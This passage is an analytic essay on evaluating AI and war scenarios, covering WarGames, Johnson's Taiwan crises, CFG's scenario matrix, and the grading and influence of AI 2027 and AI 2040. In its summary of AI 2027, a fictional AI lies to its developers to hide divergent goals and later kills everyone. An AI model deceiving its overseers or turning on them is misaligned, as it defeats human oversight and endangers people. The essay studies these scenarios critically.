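Part of the trouble is that "minimal" can refer to the change an author makes or to the size of the result. Historians usually mean the change. A story that starts from a clearer ballot paper in Florida in 2000 makes a small change, even if the Iraq war then never happens. By that standard, a writer in 2020 who let AI progress continue at its existing rate had changed nothing, however strange 2026 looked, and a writer who kept 2026 familiar had to explain why progress slowed. Read this way, the rule would have allowed much more of what happened, but it would still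 have excluded a story that needed a new kind of computer, a sudden alliance and a perfectly efficient army all at once.

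## How to judge a scenario meant to be useful rather than accurate

Authors can avoid arguments about plausibility by saying that their scenario is meant to be useful, whether or not it comes true. This is sometimes a good defence. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and almost starts a world war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

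The film was useful because it prompted officials to look at real computers. Its plot never came true, but what they learned didn't depend on the plot.

### The argument and the main objection

The argument that a false scenario can be useful has four premises:

1. A planning tool is useful if it improves decisions.
2. A scenario can improve a decision by revealing something true, such as a weakness in a plan, even if its events never happen.
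3. This particular scenario does so.
4. The improvement is worth more than the scenario costs, including any effort it draws away from other dangers.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and *WarGames* is good evidence for the second. But both apply to scenarios in general, so they don't help us tell a good scenario from a bad one. The third and fourth premises are about particular readers and budgets, and authors often leave them out.

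Critics object that calling a scenario "useful" protects it from refutation. The author can take credit if events match the scenario, say it was never a prediction if they don't, and blame officials who ignore it.

This objection works only against an author who calls a scenario useful without saying which decision should change. For example, the earlier story about criminals who shut down a small country's ports in 2028 could include the claim that an inspection would find at least one major port with no backup for its scheduling system. Someone could check that claim within a month, without waiting for 2028.

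### Four uses and how each can fail

Scenarios have several uses, and one that serves a particular use well may be worthless for another.

| Use | A possible test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing assumptions | Planners list their plan's assumptions before and after reading. | The second list contains no new load-bearing assumption. |
| Rehearsing decisions | Two groups, chosen at random, face an unfamiliar crisis after only one has rehearsed. | The group that rehearsed does no better. |
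| Finding gaps | Inspectors look for the missing equipment, plan or legal power in the real world. | It isn't missing, or it is and nobody supplies it. |
| Persuading | Readers give a probability before and after, then compare any change with the evidence they learned. | Their probability rises although they learned no new evidence. |

A scenario can reveal a gap in preparations without prompting enough change. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They recognised that many residents had no car and would need help to leave. They had not finished arranging the transport when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

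Scenarios used for rehearsal need the most realism, because people practise with whatever information and deadlines the author gives them. Officers who rehearse with perfect information about the enemy's submarines may learn to wait for it before acting. A scenario with absurd technology can still expose an assumption in a plan, if the plan depends on that assumption.

A scenario written to persuade is different because it can achieve its author's aim while harming the reader. A vivid story may win money for a programme that doesn't deserve it, especially since adding detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Readers can protect themselves by asking for an equally detailed story in which the programme turns out to be a waste.

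### Why usefulness still depends on probability

Suppose a defence ministry has to choose between two plans, and the better one depends on how quickly armed forces adopt AI. The payoffs are invented.

| | AI diffuses slowly | AI diffuses fast |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −20 |
| Plan B | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability of fast diffusion. The average payoffs are

Plan A: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

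Plan B: 8(1 − p) + 4p = 8 − 4p

Plan B is better when 8 − 4*p* is greater than 10 − 30*p*, or when *p* is greater than 2/26 (about 8%).

Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance of fast diffusion at 3% and prefers plan A. It then reads a scenario about fast diffusion, raises its estimate to 12% and switches to plan B. If the scenario revealed a real route to fast adoption and 12% is justified, the switch gains about 1.1 points on average. If the story was merely vivid and 3% was right, the switch loses about 1.2 points on average. If the ministry had started at 30%, it would already have chosen plan B, and the scenario would not have changed its choice.

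The scenario should change the ministry's choice between these plans only if fast diffusion is more than about 8% likely, so an author who refuses to give any probability is still relying on one. But analysts can agree on the choice without agreeing on a probability, as with the navy's three frigates.

A scenario can also help by suggesting a new plan. Suppose that reading about fast diffusion gives someone the idea for plan C, a small modification of plan A that yields 9.5 if diffusion is slow and 2 if it is fast. Plan C is the best of the three whenever *p* is between about 2% and 43%. Analysts whose estimates range from 5% to 40% would have split between plans A and B, but they can all support plan C. The choice doesn't depend on probability only if one plan is at least as good as every alternative in every future, which is rare because precautions usually have some drawback.

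### Johnson's two wars over Taiwan

*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses two fictional crises to examine the paradox in its title. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this paradox in the 1960s as the possibility that the safer two nuclear powers feel from all-out war, the more willing they may be to fight small ones. Under the "red-line" interpretation, those small conflicts carry a negligible risk of nuclear war, while under the "brinkmanship" interpretation, nobody can remove the risk, and states exploit it to win concessions.

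In the first story, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 06:30. China and the United States each have an AI system that interprets the other side's moves and recommends responses, but neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The American system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber over the strait. The Chinese system takes this as a sign of an imminent attack and recommends striking American bases first. By 07:55 the American system has recommended a limited nuclear response, and millions of people die in the exchange that follows.

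The second story begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese drones that are out of contact with headquarters cripple an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a naval base on Hainan Island that also houses China's missile submarines. Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii.

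Both stories expose assumptions well. Many proposals for safe military AI require a person to approve any use of nuclear weapons. In the first story, people do approve the strikes, but they have only minutes to decide and rely on advice they can't check. Anyone who defends the rule should say how much time and independent information the person approving a strike will have. The second story points to a possible gap that a government could look for now by checking its war plans for conventional targets that also house nuclear forces.

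The stories are much weaker as a test of the theory. Johnson says they "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the red-line interpretation, and concludes that they support the brinkmanship one. But a story can only refute the claim that a small conflict could never lead to nuclear war. The red-line claim is that such escalation is very unlikely, and one imagined case can't show how often it would happen.

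Testing Johnson's hypothesis that AI makes unintended nuclear use more likely also requires comparing each crisis with the same crisis without the AI systems, which he doesn't do. He advises authors to explore paths on which a crisis calms down, yet nuclear weapons go off in both of his scenarios. A better test would be to give many teams the same opening in a war game, half of them with AI advisers, and count how many escalate, which would at least provide evidence about how the players behave.

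He acknowledges that this kind of fiction uses hypotheses nobody can falsify. He also warns that it can be used to persuade, as when American think tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a war with China, to argue for moving American forces to Asia faster. He says his own stories have no such agenda. The first story begins by dating the nuclear exchange to 12 December but sets the crisis on 14 June. This inconsistency doesn't matter to the theory, but an instructor would have to correct it before using the story as a rehearsal.

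### The Centre for Future Generations' nine questions

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios of advanced AI. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG describes them as "not predictive" and wants officials to test policies against them.

CFG began with 25 factors and chose nine, partly because they could change important decisions and seemed fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether China and the United States have each launched a huge project to win an AI race. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types, from which it developed the final set.

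This is unusually transparent, so readers can check what CFG left out. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, and some of these exclusions are doubtful.

- *An AI race without automated research.* CFG considers this unrealistic because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without such rapid gains. But governments have raced to build battleships and missiles, neither of which could design its own successor.
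- *A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead.* CFG rules out this pair unless there is an international agreement. By the definitions in its own list, however, both answers would be "yes" if a Chinese developer led everyone by a year. A ministry concerned with the balance of power would want to consider that case.
- *Powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale.* (Anyone can download an open model.) CFG accepts that this is plausible but left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers.

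The third exclusion undermines the scenarios as a test of policy. An official deciding whether to restrict open models would see only futures in which those models do great harm, so a ban would look better than it should. To test a precaution fairly, planners also need a future in which it turns out unnecessary.

CFG also left out whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. It treated this as a consequence of the other factors because it assumed superintelligence would probably bring a decisive advantage. That assumption replaces the hidden-missile argument, with its separate doubts about tracking, decoys and trust. The scenarios can help a ministry think about who will have advanced AI, but they are of little use for judging whether its submarines will stay safe.

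A Canadian exercise had a similar purpose. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a March 2025 workshop of about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. The organisers chose five scenarios for 2030 that would reveal neglected risks, and told readers to ask "What if they occurred?" instead of whether they would. Yet the report also urges governments to prepare for superintelligence within five years, which is justified only if that scenario is likely enough to matter. As evidence that it is, the report cites the rate of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists.

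### *AI 2027* and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They wanted the scenario to be concrete enough for people to check later who had been right. They also hoped to notice questions that a more abstract discussion would miss, so the scenario was meant to be useful as well.

They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, and asked each time what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

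In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, while a Chinese rival stays a few months behind. In 2027 OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, apparently to hide that its goals differ from theirs. The news leaks, and a small group of executives and officials has to decide what to do.

In the "race" ending they continue, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they go back to a less capable model, bring in outside researchers and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. The AI Futures Project later summarised the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

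The goal of accuracy applies less to the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular result, but they added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The AI Futures Project says it was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good result. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence that they could imagine such an outcome than that they expected it.

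### Changing dates

Readers often took the title of AI 2027 as a firm date. When they published the scenario, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. These views are consistent, since someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive later. The authors first put the medians in a footnote, then moved them to the foreword after people misunderstood.

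Kokotajlo's forecast dates have since moved both earlier and later. By early 2026, his median for AGI had slipped to about 2030. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder |
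|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

The April change followed faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strong performance of Claude Opus 4.6, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In that update, Lifland's median was January 2030 and his 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

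METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move all of their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI help was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

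Within eight months, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years, almost as long as the period the scenario covers, so a planner would have been unwise to treat any of the dates as settled. These revisions aren't a fault in themselves, because forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

### What the grades measure

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. On quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July they revised the 65% figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

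The single figure covers very uneven results. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. By September 2026, the largest AI company in the story was earning $38 billion a year, while the real Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, as Todd points out.

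The grade also depends on how one averages the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sensible, but they were grading their own work. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate recent forecasts of AI, but he relies on their 70% to 90% figure, so his verdict isn't independent.

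### The strategic claims

Almost all the graded numbers are about capability, computing power and money. They don't show whether a short lead in AI would give a state a decisive military advantage, whether governments would attack each other's data centres, or whether an advanced AI would turn on its developers. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* said that a claim that a model shares its developers' goals can't be graded like a benchmark score.

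The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead at the end of 2025 to be no more than two months. The size of the lead affects the main decision in the plot, because a company can slow down for a while and stay in front if it has a comfortable lead, but otherwise needs its competitors to slow down too.

In the story's chapter "China Wakes Up", China also gathers its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this had not happened by August. The estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind looks roughly right. The biggest miss was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had barely moved.

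Judging the story by its pace makes the Chinese prediction hard to refute. In the story, China acts in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. If real events move at 75% of the story's pace, those 15 months become 20, and China isn't due to act until about the end of 2026. At 65%, they become 23, and the date moves to the spring of 2027. Unless the authors set a deadline, they could always say that an event that hasn't happened is late. It is also unclear why political decisions in Beijing should keep pace with programming benchmarks.

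### Evidence of influence

Roughly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. The Canadian workshop's report cites it. Kokotajlo testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate on 30 September 2026.

This shows that the authors have the attention of powerful people, but not that the scenario changed any decision. The evidence for *WarGames* includes a question from the president, an inquiry and a signed directive. Similar evidence for *AI 2027* would be an official's account of a changed plan, or a document that changed after its author read the scenario.

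A scenario proven to influence decisions could still do harm. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope their scenario won't come true and that they don't want it to be self-fulfilling. But a reader who reads that China is only months behind may decide to speed up AI development. An evaluation would have to look for decisions that made a race more likely as well as those that made one less likely.

### *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy

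The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a strategy called Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which companies would otherwise have built in 2030. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. Each country also remains able to destroy the other's computing power, as in the sabotage threats described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

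The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they say that the effects they describe after its adoption are predictions. The scenario is therefore a conditional claim that can't be scored unless governments sign the agreement. People could still test parts of it today. For example, one team could build a hidden data centre and a team of inspectors could try to find it.

The authors argue that most AI policies fail "scenario scrutiny", in which someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story of the policy succeeding. This could expose gaps, because the writer has to replace a phrase like "the two sides verify compliance" with particular inspectors at particular sites. But a writer who wants the policy to succeed can keep choosing convenient events. In the story, Plan A works "only in the nick of time". A stricter version would let a critic choose what goes wrong and require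 the writer to repair the plan and list the changes. If there were none, readers could reasonably doubt that the scrutiny had been serious.

Probability also matters when a scenario is meant to be useful. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040*, they called Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", which is a claim about its chances. A government that uses its influence to pursue an unlikely treaty may have less left for a modest agreement it could get. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

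### Preparing for the wrong future

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Planners would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially ones nobody has prepared for. Defence ministries already plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The two plans from earlier show when this advice works. If every analyst puts the chance of fast diffusion above 8%, more debate about the number is pointless. But if half of them say 3% and half say 15%, the choice depends on who is right, and the ministry should either try to settle the disagreement or look for a plan like C.

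Sarma and colleagues add that planning for hard cases often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones. This is true of a good communications network but less true of forces on high alert, which guard against the surprise attacks in RAND's early scenarios but make accidental war more likely. Even a harmless precaution uses money and attention. In the example, a ministry that chooses plan B gives up two points if diffusion is slow.

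Including a future in which the danger never arrives helps keep this cost in view. *What if the U.S. Military Neglects AI?* (Kallenborn, 2019) describes three versions of 2040 in which American forces have little AI. In "AI Explosion", masses of drones dominate the battlefield. In "AI Trinity", they also hunt nuclear submarines well enough to weaken deterrence. In "AI Fizzle", AI brings only modest improvements, and the United States may be safer because it spent its money on other things while its rivals bought overhyped AI.

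Kallenborn then looks for measures that would help in all three futures, and recommends better electronic and cyber warfare to disrupt enemy machines. These would help more in "AI Fizzle", where a well-placed jammer can defeat a whole swarm, than in "AI Explosion", where drones need fewer outside signals and are harder to disrupt. The money could also go to attacking enemy air defences, which he thinks might matter more than AI in the short run if AI disappoints.
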